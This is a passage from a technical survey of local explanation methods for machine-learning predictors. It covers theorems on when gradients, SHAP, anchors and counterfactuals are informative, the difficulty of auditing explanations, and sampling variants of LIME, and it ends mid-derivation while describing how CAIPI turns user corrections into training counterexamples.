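$$\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}}=\{g\in\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}}: \mathcal{E}(g,x_0)=\mathcal{E}(f,x_0)\}$$

Here $f$ is the actual predictor and $\mathcal{E}(g,x_0)$ is the explanation of $g$ at $x_0$.

Almost any explanation eliminates something, so the definition of "informative" asks for more. Draw a random sample $S$ of $n$ inputs and consider all the sets of outputs that the remaining predictors could produce on it. The explanation is informative if, for large enough $n$, it has some chance of shrinking that collection:

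$$\Pr_S\bigl(\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}}|_S\subsetneq\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}}|_S\bigr)>0$$

An explanation that repeats the prediction is perfectly faithful but uninformative. The same is true, less obviously, of a decision tree's gradient. A tree's output is constant between splits, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. A zero gradient at $x_0$ therefore rules out only trees that split exactly at $x_0$, and moving such a split very slightly gives a tree with the same outputs on the sample and a zero gradient at $x_0$.

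What a local explanation can establish also depends on what the user already knows. If she knows that the model is linear, the gradient and the output at one known input determine the model. If she also knows all the model's slopes, the gradient adds no information.

### Gradients and curvature

Suppose a lender's predictor gives an applicant a score of 0.5, and the gradient shows the score rising by 0.1 per €10,000 of income. One predictor that fits this explanation rises at that rate for some distance on either side of her income. Another falls by 0.1 per €10,000, except in a €10-wide band around her income, where its curve bends smoothly upwards and then down again. Both have the same output and gradient at her income, but if she earned €1,000 more, the first would raise her score and the second would lower it.

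Günther and colleagues use the same idea to prove that gradients are uninformative for differentiable functions in general. Let $g$ be any differentiable function with the same output as $f$ at $x_0$, and consider any finite random sample. With continuous data, no sample point falls exactly on $x_0$, so some small ball around $x_0$ contains none of them. Replacing $g$ with $f$ in the inner half of the ball and joining the two smoothly in the outer half gives a function with the same output and gradient as $f$ at $x_0$, and the same outputs as $g$ on the whole sample. The gradient at $x_0$ therefore does not rule out any set of outputs on the sample.

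Limiting how steep the predictor can be doesn't help, because the slope can still change abruptly. Limiting how fast the slope changes does. If the gradient can change by at most $\beta$ per unit of distance, then

$$\bigl|g(x)-g(x_0)-\nabla g(x_0)\cdot(x-x_0)\bigr|\le\frac{\beta}{2}\lVert x-x_0\rVert^2$$

Suppose the lender's model measures income in units of €10,000. An increase of $\lambda$ units then changes the score by at least $0.1\lambda-\beta\lambda^2/2$, which is positive for any $\lambda$ below $0.2/\beta$. If $\beta=0.1$, any increase of less than €20,000 is certain to raise the score, but if $\beta=10$, the guarantee covers only increases of less than €200. The predictor with the narrow band would need a $\beta$ of at least 400, so either value of $\beta$ rules it out.

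$\beta$ is hard to determine for a real predictor. Günther and colleagues show that a gradient also becomes informative if it comes with a guaranteed limit on how fast it changes within a stated radius. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's robustness estimate resembles such a limit, but it comes from a search for the largest change among nearby inputs, which the search can miss. The estimate would then be too low, so it is evidence of smoothness but doesn't guarantee it.

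### SHAP, anchors, counterfactuals and LIME

The same paper proves similar results for three other kinds of explanation. SHAP here means exactly computed Shapley values. An anchor is a rule that the input satisfies, such as "income above €40,000 and age under 50", together with its precision, the share of matching inputs that get the same label. A counterfactual is an input with a different label. (In explanatory interactive learning, "counterexample" means something else, an altered copy that keeps its label.)

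| Explanation | Uninformative for | Informative for |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | all differentiable functions; all polynomials | functions with limited slope and curvature |
| SHAP | trees of any depth | trees of limited depth |
| Anchor, precision below 100% | trees of any depth | trees of limited depth |
| Anchor, precision 100% | | trees of any depth |
| Any counterfactual | trees of any depth; continuous functions | trees of limited depth |
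| Closest counterfactual | | trees of any depth; continuous functions |

The result holds for SHAP even though Shapley values use outputs far from $x_0$, because they depend only on the predictor's average output and its outputs at points that share at least one exact coordinate with $x_0$. With continuous columns, a random sample almost never includes such a point. A deep enough tree can therefore put a tiny leaf around each sample point, give that leaf any output, and correct the average elsewhere. A tree of depth $K$ has at most $2^K$ leaves, so fitting a large enough sample can use them all and leave no freedom to match the Shapley values as well.

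SHAP is uninformative even for sums of unrestricted one-column trees, where each Shapley value is exactly that column's contribution minus its average. A user who knows what an income of €30,000 contributes still doesn't know what an income of €31,000 contributes.

The closest counterfactual is informative because every point nearer to $x_0$ must have the original label. Practical search programs usually can't guarantee that they have found the closest one.

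There is no separate theorem for LIME. Günther and colleagues describe it as a variant of the gradient and say many of their negative results also apply to explanations derived from the gradient. LIME's attributions generally can't be derived from the gradient at one point, because they depend on outputs from a whole neighbourhood. A similar argument still seems to work for tables with continuous columns. LIME uses the predictor's outputs on 5,000 copies, and new random rows will almost never match any of those copies. A flexible enough predictor could agree with $f$ on all the copies and return anything on the new rows.

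This argument fails for a short text. "Not very good" has only eight masked versions, and LIME's attributions restrict the outputs on those eight. But the two predictors at the start of this section both satisfy these restrictions and still differ on "good". Günther and colleagues limit their theorems to tabular data.

### Certainty and probability

The definition is very demanding. For deep trees, it counts an anchor with 98% precision as uninformative, because the exceptions could include any finite set of points. Yet a user can predict with 98% confidence the decision for a random applicant who matches the rule. "Uninformative" means that the user can't rule out any set of outputs for certain, even if she has good evidence about which outputs are likely. Günther and colleagues leave a probabilistic version to future work.

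Their positive results are weak in a different way, because an informative explanation may rule out very little. A tree of depth 20 can have over a million leaves, and the proof for SHAP relies on a sample large enough to use every leaf. They call informativeness necessary but not sufficient for a useful explanation.

Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026), in *Probabilistic Linear Explanations*, build explanations around a probabilistic guarantee instead. They describe each input by yes-or-no features and fit a weighted sum of at most $k$ of them, which must equal the predictor's output at $x$. They then look at other inputs for which the sum has the same value. The relevance error is the average squared difference between the predictor's outputs on those inputs and its output on $x$, divided by four. They prove that

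$$\text{relevance error}\le(1+e^{-\sigma})^k\times\text{fidelity error}$$

where the fidelity error is the surrogate's average squared error, also divided by four, and $\sigma$ sets how closely the test inputs cluster around $x$. For five features, the factor is 32 with no clustering and 1.9 at $\sigma=2$.

The bound needs no assumption about the predictor's inner workings, and a program can estimate the fidelity error with black-box queries. Koriche and colleagues found in their experiments that their explanations consistently had a lower relevance error than LIME's. LIME sometimes had the lower fidelity error, which they attribute to the fact that its explanation doesn't have to match the predictor's output at $x$. The guarantee covers only inputs drawn from the chosen distribution, which varies each feature independently and so can produce inputs describing people who couldn't exist.

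### A session of explanations

Günther and colleagues prove that their negative results for single explanations also hold for any finite number of explanations. The series of explanations a user sees in an interactive loop therefore need not show her how the whole predictor behaves. A flexible predictor can match each explanation by changing its behaviour on a very small part of the input space, so the explanations do not constrain its behaviour elsewhere.

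Overlapping anchors are an exception. Suppose one rule has a precision of 90% for "approve", and a second rule covers an eighth of the same applicants, with a precision of 80% for "reject" among them. The rejections under the second rule make up 10% of the first group, which is all the rejections in that group. The model must therefore approve every applicant covered by the first rule but not the second, so combining the two anchors gives a rule with 100% precision.

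The theorem assumes that all the explanations describe the same predictor. This holds while a user works through a batch, but if the program retrains after every answer, each explanation describes a different predictor. Combining them then requires a further assumption about how much retraining changed the predictor.

Günther and colleagues say that uninformative explanations may not be a serious problem in exploratory data analysis or code debugging, where they serve as heuristics. Correcting a model is only partly like debugging. A programmer who follows a misleading hint will usually find out when she inspects or runs the code, but CAIPI turns a user's objection into training examples without first checking that the predictor relied on the rejected component. The process would be closer to debugging if CAIPI deleted the component and queried the predictor before accepting the correction.

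The comparison fails when the user finds nothing to correct. If she sees twenty sensible explanations and concludes that the classifier doesn't use snow, she is making a claim about photographs she hasn't seen. Twenty explanations without snow are therefore a poor reason to stop looking, although a single one that included it would be a good reason to investigate.

### Too few points to audit

An auditor could try to check explanations by comparing them with the predictor's outputs on other people's data. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, ask how much data this takes. They treat an explanation as a region $R_x$ around the input $x$ and a simple classifier $g_x$ that is supposed to match the predictor inside it. The local loss is the share of real data in the region on which the two disagree:

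$$L(x)=\Pr\bigl[g_x(x')\ne f(x')\mid x'\in R_x\bigr]$$

The auditor chooses a tolerable loss and estimates how many inputs have explanations whose loss exceeds it. She sees $n$ randomly drawn inputs with their predictions and explanations, but can't query the predictor. To check an explanation directly, she needs other data points inside its region. If each region holds a share $\lambda$ of the data, she can expect about $n\lambda$ points in each. A sample of 1,000 gives her about ten per region when $\lambda$ is 1%, and usually none when it is one in a million.

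She might hope to combine weak evidence from many regions, but Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that this can't rescue her in general. For any auditing method there are a predictor and a set of explanations on which it gives a wrong estimate at least a third of the time, unless $n$ exceeds roughly

$$\frac{c_0}{\epsilon\,\lambda^{1-c_1\epsilon}}$$

where $\epsilon$ is the larger of her two error tolerances and $c_0$ and $c_1$ are constants. For small tolerances, the required sample grows almost in proportion to $1/\lambda$. They also give a method that succeeds with a sample proportional to $1/\lambda$, so large regions do make auditing feasible.

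The region a local explanation covers can be tiny when the data has many dimensions. In one example, the data lies on three concentric spheres, and the predictor gives the middle sphere one label and the other two the opposite label. An explanation consists of a ball around a point on the outer sphere and a flat boundary inside the ball. The spheres curve too much for a flat boundary to separate them within a large ball, and a ball small enough for the boundary to work contains hardly any data. In $d$ dimensions, either the local loss is at least 1/6 or the ball holds at most $3^{1-d}$ of the data. This upper limit is one point in 19,683 for ten dimensions and about one in 1.2 billion for twenty.

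LIME fits this framework loosely because it approximates the model linearly near the input, but its kernel has no sharp boundary to define a region. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg expect LIME's regions to be extremely small for photographs, since almost no other natural photograph would fall inside them. SHAP doesn't fit because it has neither a clear region nor a local classifier.

Users who see only a session's items, predictions and explanations are in the auditor's position, even if nobody is trying to deceive them. Unlike them, the program running the loop can generate new inputs inside the region and query the predictor on them. With about 400 queries, it would be able to estimate how often the explanation and the predictor disagree on generated inputs to within five percentage points, regardless of the input dimension. This estimates the loss on real data only if the generated inputs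 resemble real ones.

That condition matters even to someone with full access to the predictor. *Learning Conditional Averages* (Bressan, Brukhim et al., 2026) studies how to estimate the average label in a neighbourhood of each input, which is what checking an anchor requires. It shows that this can be impossible from any fixed amount of data even when the predictor is fully known, because the averages also depend on where the data lies. The hard case is again many small regions that don't overlap.

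### Testing one feature

Before correcting a predictor, a user may only want to know whether its output responds to one feature. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, treat this as a statistical test in which the user decides from the attribution whether the predictor responds to the feature. The test's sensitivity is the minimum probability that she correctly identifies a predictor that responds, and its specificity is the corresponding probability for one that doesn't.

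They prove that for some methods,

$$\text{specificity}\le 1-\text{sensitivity}$$

which is no better than guessing. The theorem covers every method that is complete and linear, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients, a method that averages gradients between a baseline input and the real one. Complete means that the attributions have Lundberg and Lee's local accuracy, with the average output on baseline data as the base value. Linear means that if the predictor is a sum of one-feature functions, each attribution depends only on its own feature's function.

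Completeness makes the attributions depend on outputs far from the input. One can therefore give an attribution any chosen value by changing the predictor only away from the input. A feature's attribution can be zero even if the predictor responds strongly to that feature near the input, or large even if the predictor doesn't respond to it there at all. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of eligibility rules for clinical trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that a rule had no effect on the survival results, which is not a valid inference in general.

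The proof assumes that the feature takes many values, that some baseline data lies outside the neighbourhood, and that the predictor can take flexible shapes within the neighbourhood. Neural networks usually meet the last condition, but linear models don't. The guarantee also has to hold for every predictor in the class, so one contrived predictor can break it. To see how much this matters, Bilodeau and colleagues looked at the simple family $ax^n-x$, with $a$ drawn from a normal distribution. For a range of baselines, a complete and linear attribution at $x=1$ had the opposite sign to the slope for more than a quarter of the predictors.

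They also tested ordinary trained networks on five tabular and three image datasets. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost every case. LIME and gradients sometimes did much better on the tabular data. The theorem doesn't cover LIME, because LIME isn't complete. On images, where the features were single pixels, every method was close to guessing. The LIME results may not apply to the LIME package, because the tested version added Gaussian noise to the input and used no bins. Their definition of LIME also omits the intercept, so it would give nonzero attributions even for a predictor that always returned the same positive number.

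Bilodeau and colleagues show that a gradient can reveal whether the output responds to a small enough change. Their proof lets "small enough" depend on the predictor, so a user who doesn't know the predictor's curvature can't tell how large a change the answer holds for.

Attributions for groups of features can preserve some of the missing information. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that single-feature attributions can fail on very simple functions with one group of correlated features, where grouped attributions succeed. In the example at the start of this section, a separate term for "not" and "good" together would distinguish the two predictors, since it would be −0.7 for the first and +0.1 for the second.

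For a question about one feature, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend querying the predictor directly. If its output can change by at most $L$ per unit, their test draws $n$ random values of the feature within a distance $\delta$ and checks whether the output moves. It never raises a false alarm, and it detects a change of size $\varepsilon$ with probability

$$1-\left(1-\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

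With $L=1$, $\delta=0.05$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, five queries give a 92% chance of detection. Testing ten pixels together under the same conditions takes about 20,000 queries to exceed a 90% chance, because the required number grows exponentially with the number of features. The user also has to know $L$, which adds another assumption about the predictor. The one-query deletion test for a single word doesn't require $L$, because the word is either present or absent.

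## Sampling methods that make explanations steadier or more faithful

The one-query deletion test checks a single component, so a user facing hundreds of words or patches still needs a good list to choose from. Knab and colleagues group LIME variants by the step they change and the problem they address. They warn that fixing one problem can worsen another. For example, sampling closer to the input can slow down the computation.

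### Drawing more copies

Teso and Kersting used the simplest remedy in CAIPI, running LIME ten times on each item and keeping the $k$ components that appeared most often. They say this made the explanations substantially more stable, but give no figure.

The review "not very good" shows roughly what to expect. With 100 copies, a single run ranks "very" above "good" 26% of the time. If ten such runs vote on the second place, "very" wins if it comes out ahead in six or more, or in half of the five-all ties:

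$$\sum_{m=6}^{10}\binom{10}{m}0.26^m\,0.74^{10-m}+\frac12\binom{10}{5}0.26^5\,0.74^5\approx0.06$$

The ten runs use 1,000 queries in total. One run of 1,000 copies uses the same number but makes the mistake only about 0.1% of the time. Voting does worse because it counts a run in which "good" barely leads as much as one in which it leads clearly. Averaging the attributions of all three words over the ten runs would bring the error rate back to about 0.1%. Separate runs do have the advantage of revealing close calls, such as a word listed in six runs out of ten. CAIPI kept only the winners, so its users couldn't see which words were close calls.

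S-LIME instead decides during the computation how many copies are enough. It builds on the version of LIME that adds components one at a time, each time taking the one most closely related to whatever the surrogate doesn't yet explain. Let $\hat c_1$ and $\hat c_2$ be the covariances of the two leading candidates with that unexplained part. S-LIME accepts the leader if

$$\hat c_1-\hat c_2>Z_\alpha\sqrt{\frac{2s^2}{n}}$$

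where $n$ is the number of copies, $s^2/n$ is the estimated variance of the difference, and $Z_\alpha$ is the cutoff for an accepted error rate $\alpha$. The factor of 2 allows for the sampling error of a second run, since the aim is to predict whether a rerun would choose the same component. If the test fails, S-LIME estimates from the size of the shortfall how many copies would pass, draws them and starts again. For "not very good", a 5% test needs about 550 copies to put "good" ahead of "very".

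Selecting features one at a time adds further instability. *S-LIME* gives the example of a predictor that is exactly $x_1+0.75x_2+0.7x_3$. A fit to all three features would recover these coefficients in every run, but with 1,000 samples, about 20% of runs selected $x_3$ before $x_2$. When the procedure makes its second selection, neither feature's effect has been accounted for, so each feature's effect adds noise to the estimate of the other's. Limiting the number of features can therefore make explanations vary even when the surrogate can match the predictor perfectly.

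Using more copies can make explanations much steadier. One test used a recurrent neural network that predicted sepsis from 600 inputs per patient. For one patient, LIME's top five had an average Jaccard overlap of 0.26 over 20 runs of 1,000 copies each. S-LIME, which could use up to 100,000 copies, raised the overlap to 1.0. For another patient, it raised the overlap from 0.18 to 0.78. S-LIME needs a cap because no number of copies can rank two components with equal effects. When it reaches the cap, it returns an ordinary list, though reporting a tie would be more accurate.

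### Surrogates that report their uncertainty

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Post hoc Explanations*, keep LIME's regression but treat its attributions as uncertain quantities. Their method, BayesLIME, assumes that

$$f(h(z))=w\cdot z+\varepsilon,\qquad \varepsilon\sim\mathcal N\!\left(0,\frac{s^2}{\pi(z)}\right)$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the surrogate's error and $s$ its typical size on a copy of weight 1. With the same copies and kernel, the central estimate of each attribution equals LIME's. BayesLIME adds a credible interval, a range that contains the attribution with, say, 95% probability if the assumptions hold.

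The intervals also give a way to plan. After $S$ initial copies, the number still needed for a 95% interval that extends $W$ on either side of the attribution is about

$$G=\frac{4s^2}{\bar\pi\,(W/1.96)^2}-S$$

where $\bar\pi$ is the average weight of a copy. In the equal-weight example, $s$ is 0.175, so a margin of 0.02 takes 1,176 copies in total and a margin of 0.01 takes four times as many. A program can work this out from a small first batch and decide whether the explanation is worth the wait.

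Slack and colleagues report that their explanations were on average 53% more stable than those of LIME and SHAP. Adding intervals doesn't change the central estimates for a given set of copies, so any gain must come from drawing more copies or choosing them better. BayesLIME can choose them better through "focused sampling", which favours copies whose output the surrogate is least able to predict. Focused sampling reached the desired certainty up to twice as fast as random sampling.

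The interval covers only sampling error. Slack and colleagues prove that with unlimited copies its width shrinks to zero, while the error term converges to the misfit between the linear surrogate and the predictor. They describe the attributions as converging to the "true" importance scores, but these are only the weights of the best-fitting linear surrogate under the chosen settings. With a million equally weighted copies of "not very good", the interval for "good" would run from about +0.049 to +0.051, although the word lowers this review's score by 0.3.

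The error term would still be about 0.175 in this case, which is a useful warning if the program displays it. Neither quantity covers the choice of kernel width, components or replacement values, because BayesLIME treats these as fixed. The intervals can also be too narrow when the weights are very uneven, for the same reason as those in the Coefficients Stability Index.

BayLIME, a different method with a similar name, lets the programmer supply prior knowledge about the attributions. *Select Wisely and Explain* (Saini and Prasad, 2021) describes the result as a weighted sum of that prior knowledge and the estimates from new samples. If the two have equal weight, the spread between runs halves because the prior is the same each time. If the prior gives a feature zero attribution, that feature's estimated attribution halves too. Someone who assumed that the husky classifier ignored snow could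 therefore weaken the evidence of its reliance on snow in every run. In an interactive loop, it seems safer to base a prior on tests of the predictor than on the user's view of what ought to matter.

### Fixed neighbourhoods and nearer copies

DLIME removes the random draw. It clusters the training data, uses the input's nearest neighbours to select a cluster, and fits the surrogate to the real records in it. This avoids invented rows with impossible combinations, such as a 19-year-old with 30 years of experience. But it requires access to the training data, and *S-LIME* points out that a lack of nearby records can be a problem. If the cluster's members are far from the input, DLIME gives the same poor local explanation every time. In an interactive loop, the clusters can also shift as the program adds examples, so the explanation may change for reasons unrelated to the predictor.

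GLIME, the framework by Tan and colleagues, keeps the random draw and gets rid of the weights. Its binomial version, meant for LIME with squared Euclidean distance, draws masks with the biased coin used earlier to work out the effect of the kernel width. It keeps each component with probability $p=1/(1+e^{-1/\sigma^2})$ and gives every copy equal weight. This preserves LIME's target because LIME's chance of drawing a mask, multiplied by the mask's weight, is

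$$2^{-d}\,\pi(z)=C\prod_{j=1}^{d}p^{z_j}(1-p)^{1-z_j},\qquad C=\frac{1}{(2p)^{d}}$$

The product over $j$ is the probability of getting the mask $z$ from the biased coin. LIME's expected weighted error is therefore $C$ times the plain expected error under the biased draw. Multiplying an error by a positive constant doesn't change where its minimum is, so both procedures have the same target. If LIME's fit includes a ridge penalty, the biased-draw fit has to use that penalty divided by $C$, or the targets will differ.

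Every copy now counts fully, so the effective sample size equals the number of queries. Tan and colleagues found that GLIME gave stable explanations of ImageNet photographs with 200 to 400 copies at a width of 0.25, where LIME was still unstable after 2,000. This result may mean little, because at that width $1-p$, the chance of removing a given patch, is about one in nine million. For a photograph with 40 patches, the chance that even one of 400 copies has a patch missing is only 0.2%. If their code follows the formula, nearly every run consisted of 400 identical photographs, and the regression returned the same attributions each time without measuring any patch's effect. GLIME also needed fewer copies than LIME at larger widths, where the masks do vary, and this is better evidence for it.

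The binomial version has the same target as LIME, so it inherits all of LIME's biases. At a width of 3, it would converge to the same misleading positive attribution for "good". Other versions of GLIME change the target. One adds a small amount of Gaussian noise to the image itself, so it needs no replacement colour and stays closer to the input. Tan and colleagues also asked people to rate explanations on a scale from 1 to 5. On correct predictions, GLIME scored 3.37 for matching people's intuition and LIME scored 2.96, which is evidence of plausibility. On wrong predictions, GLIME scored 3.42 for helping people understand the error and LIME scored 2.33.

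### Choosing the most informative copies

EAGLE, the method that Chugh, Prasad and Shah (2026) present in *Informative Perturbation Selection for Uncertainty-Aware Post-hoc Explanations*, treats the explanation itself as an active learning problem. In the interactive loop, a program chooses which items a person should label. Here, the explanation program chooses which copies the predictor should label:

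1. Draw 10 copies at random, query the predictor and fit BayesLIME's surrogate.
2. Generate 1,000 candidate copies near the input without querying the predictor.
3. Score each candidate by how much it should reduce the uncertainty in the attributions.
4. Query the predictor on the 10 best candidates and refit the surrogate.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the budget of 500 queries runs out.

The score is

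$$a(z)=\pi(z)\,z^{\top}Vz,\qquad V=(Z^{\top}\Pi Z+I)^{-1}$$

where the rows of $Z$ are the copies queried so far, $\Pi$ holds their kernel weights and $I$ is the identity matrix. $V$ records how uncertain the attributions still are and how those uncertainties are related. Suppose every copy so far has either kept both "not" and "good" or removed both. The surrogate can't tell their effects apart, so a copy with just one of them gets a high score. BayesLIME's focused sampling uses the same $z^{\top}Vz$, but without the factor $\pi(z)$, and so may pick copies far from the input.

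This score doesn't use the predictor's outputs. EAGLE spreads its copies efficiently for estimating a weighted sum, but it doesn't look for places where the predictor departs from one. For masked words or patches, a program could choose the copies once for each number of components and reuse them. That would save most of the computation, but rerunning the explanation would then be no better a test of its stability than rerunning LIME with a fixed seed.

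Chugh and colleagues prove that the number of queries needed grows in proportion to the number of components and to $1/\nu^2$, where $\nu$ is the acceptable error. They assume that the predictor is a weighted sum plus random noise, and that the chosen copies keep adding information about every component.

They compared EAGLE with eight other methods on 50 inputs from each of six datasets. The predictors were random forests for the four tabular datasets and neural networks for the two image datasets. Besides the methods above, the baselines included US-LIME, which selects copies near the decision boundary, Tilia, which fits a small decision tree, and UnRAvEL, Saini and Prasad's method. UnRAvEL replaces the linear surrogate with a Gaussian process, a flexible curve with its own uncertainty estimate, and samples points close to the input where that uncertainty is high.

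The table gives the average Jaccard overlap between the top five components of repeated runs, and the time for one explanation with 500 copies on COMPAS, a dataset about reoffending.

| Method | COMPAS | German credit | Adult income | Magic telescope | MNIST digits | ImageNet | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.11 |
| BayLIME | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.14 |
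| BayesLIME | 0.77 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 14.6 |
| GLIME | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.92 | 0.16 |
| DLIME | 0.41 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.35 | – | – | 0.04 |
| US-LIME | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.59 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 1.7 |
| Tilia | 0.83 | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.24 |
| UnRAvEL | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.43 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 102 |
| EAGLE | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.83 | 8.2 |

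EAGLE ranked first on four datasets and second on the other two. On the income data, LIME's score of 0.67 corresponds to every pair of runs differing by one component, and EAGLE's 0.82 corresponds to about half the pairs differing by one.

Some of the other rows are puzzling. DLIME is deterministic but did not score 1 when rerun on the same data, so something other than the random masks must have varied between its runs. UnRAvEL was less stable than LIME and BayLIME here, although Saini and Prasad had found it more stable. GLIME did worse than LIME everywhere except on ImageNet. These results probably depend heavily on settings, and the ranking of the baselines may not hold elsewhere.

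EAGLE also needed fewer queries than BayesLIME. It took 310 to 390 queries to reduce the overall uncertainty in the attributions as much as BayesLIME did with 500. On a measure that combines the signs and the ranking of attributions across runs, it matched BayesLIME after 60 to 240. But EAGLE took 8.2 seconds, while LIME took 0.11 seconds for its 500 copies, so most of EAGLE's time went into choosing copies rather than querying the forest. At the rate LIME's time grew with the number of copies, it could have drawn more than 40,000 in 8 seconds, which would cut its sampling error to about a ninth. EAGLE makes sense when queries are slow or expensive, but for a small random forest, plain LIME with more copies looks like the better choice.

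These comparisons don't test whether the attributions describe the predictor correctly. The perturbed copies that EAGLE selects follow a different distribution from the ones LIME weights, so if the predictor isn't linear, the two methods can converge to different attributions. Both sets could be perfectly repeatable, and their Jaccard scores wouldn't show which was more faithful.

### Fitting the predictor more closely

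HF-LIME is designed to improve fidelity instead. In *Beyond Linear Surrogates*, Shrestha, Dubey and Liu (2025) change both the copies and the surrogate. They draw copies from a ball around the input, choosing a random direction and then a distance that follows the kernel. They then fit a sum of hinge functions such as $\max(0,x_j-t)$, which is zero up to the threshold $t$ and rises in a straight line after it, so the surrogate can change slope where the predictor does.

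Tests of HF-LIME covered five datasets, three kinds of classifier and six kernel widths. Its root mean squared error was 64.8% lower than LIME's on average. LEMON, a baseline that samples from the same kind of ball but fits an ordinary linear surrogate, had an error 47% lower than LIME's. Better sampling therefore seems to account for much of the gain. HF-LIME's hinges reduced the error by a further 32% relative to LEMON's. LEMON was better than HF-LIME in only two of the 90 combinations. The test inputs came from the same ball that LEMON and HF-LIME learn from, which puts LIME at a disadvantage.

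A more accurate surrogate doesn't always produce a more accurate list of attributions. HF-LIME computes a column's attribution by combining the coefficients of all the hinges that involve it, whether or not they are active at the input. Suppose the output is constant up to age 60 and then rises by 0.01 a year. A single hinge fits this exactly, but its coefficient gives age an attribution of 0.01 even for a 30-year-old, whose output wouldn't change if she were a few years older. The user would have to see the curve to avoid this misreading, and curves take longer to read than bars.

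*ABLE* (Khadka, Lei and colleagues, 2025) samples points near the predictor's decision boundary. It starts with 150 slightly altered copies of the input. For each copy, it searches for the smallest change that flips the predictor's label, and then for the smallest change that flips it back. The two resulting points lie close together on opposite sides of the boundary. A logistic regression fitted to all the pairs approximates the boundary, and its coefficients are the explanation.

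The best version of ABLE, which uses the predictor's gradients to find the flips, reached an average $R^2$ of 0.906 across six datasets and three kinds of neural network, compared with 0.502 for both LIME and GLIME. The only version that works with black-box access reached 0.831. Each method's score came from its own neighbourhood, and ABLE's was small, so these numbers don't show how the methods would compare on the same inputs. The black-box version was no more robust to slight changes in the input than GLIME, with an overlap of 0.901 against 0.903.

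It also took 2 to 4 seconds per explanation, about 20 times as long as LIME. Khadka and colleagues say that their fastest version, which uses gradients, needs only 300 queries, but that figure appears to count only the points in the final regression, not the searches that found them. The explanation is also narrower than LIME's. It shows what separates a rejected loan applicant from approval, but not what moves her score while she remains well below the threshold.

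### Working within a waiting user's patience

A person labelling items has to wait for each explanation, which limits how many queries a method can use. If she will wait two seconds and the predictor handles one copy every 2 milliseconds, the program can query about 1,000 copies. If each copy takes 20 milliseconds, it can query only 100, and in the "not very good" example that raises the chance of showing the wrong second word from 0.1% to 26%. Running queries in parallel helps, but choosing the copies also uses some of the two seconds. Over a session of 50 items, EAGLE's times on COMPAS would total nearly seven minutes, compared with about six seconds for LIME with the same number of queries.

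The training schedule affects which sampling methods are practical. CAIPI retrains the predictor after every answer, so the program can't prepare the next explanation while the user reads the current one. If the user works through a batch before the predictor changes, as in the debugging sessions that Pesenti and colleagues studied, the program can compute all the explanations beforehand. For many predictors, this leaves enough time for methods that need 100,000 perturbed copies of an input.

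When time is short, a program can concentrate on the parts of the explanation that affect what the user does. The cutoff between the last component shown and the first one left out matters, while the order of the top two hardly does if the user will see both. The program could apply a test like S-LIME's at the cutoff and, if the test can't separate the two components, show both and mark them as tied. It could also run the one-query deletion test on every component displayed. For a list of five, this takes 0.5% of a 1,000-query budget, and the user would see each result next to the attribution before deciding what to correct.

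## How a user's correction changes the model

Training adjusts the predictor to fit inputs and labels, so it can't directly use a user's statement that snow is irrelevant. The program has to turn the correction into extra training examples or change the quantity that training minimises.

### How CAIPI uses a correction

*Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning* (Teso and Kersting, 2019) presents CAIPI, an algorithm that turns a user's corrections into additional training examples. It follows the usual round of explanatory interactive learning, in which the program picks an unlabelled item $x$ and shows the user the predicted label with an explanation, here a vote over ten LIME runs. The user replies with the true label and a set $C$ of components listed in the explanation that she considers irrelevant. The program builds counterexamples from $C$, adds them to the labelled data along with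 $x$ and its true label, removes $x$ from the unlabelled pool and retrains the predictor. The loop stops after a set number of rounds, or earlier if the predictor is good enough.

The user's reply depends on which of three cases applies:

- **Right for the right reasons.** The label and the explanation are both correct, so the user changes nothing.
- **Wrong for the wrong reasons.** The user supplies the correct label. CAIPI doesn't ask her to correct the explanation.
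- **Right for the wrong reasons.** The label is correct but the explanation isn't, so the user marks the components that shouldn't be there.

Teso and Kersting's claim that the explanation of a wrong prediction is necessarily wrong too seems too strong. A classifier could label "not very good" as positive and correctly list "not" and "good" as the words that matter, while misjudging how they combine. Letting users correct only the label when a prediction is wrong also loses useful corrections. If the classifier labels a husky in snow as a wolf, the user can only type "husky" and can't mark the snow as irrelevant, although this mistake is the clearest evidence she is likely to see that the classifier relies on snow.

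Teso and colleagues illustrate the loop with a husky mistaken for a wolf, and in their version the user marks the snow. The counterexamples must then have the corrected label, because copies labelled "wolf" would reinforce the mistake. In *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior*, Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues (2022) define counterexamples as having a corrected label where one is needed.

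To build counterexamples, CAIPI makes $c$ copies of $x$ for each component in $C$. Each copy changes that component and keeps everything else, including the label. If $c=3$, a user who rejects four words adds twelve documents to the training data. The component's new value can be random, a chosen alternative, or the value it has in another training example of the same class. The last option fails for a perfect confounder. If every wolf in the training data stands in snow, a background taken from another wolf photograph will also show snow.

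### Why counterexamples work on a linear classifier

Teso and Kersting explain the idea with a support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that separates two classes by the widest possible gap. It scores an input as $w\cdot\phi(x)+b$, where $\phi(x)$ is the list of features. Training looks for the smallest weights $w$ that satisfy

$$y\,(w\cdot\phi(x)+b)\ge 1$$

for every example, with $y$ equal to $+1$ or $-1$. A counterexample adds one more of these constraints. Only examples that meet their constraint exactly, which lie on the edge of the gap, influence the solution. If two counterexamples $\bar x_1$ and $\bar x_2$ from the same item both lie there, they have the same score, so

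$$w\cdot\bigl(\phi(\bar x_1)-\phi(\bar x_2)\bigr)=0$$

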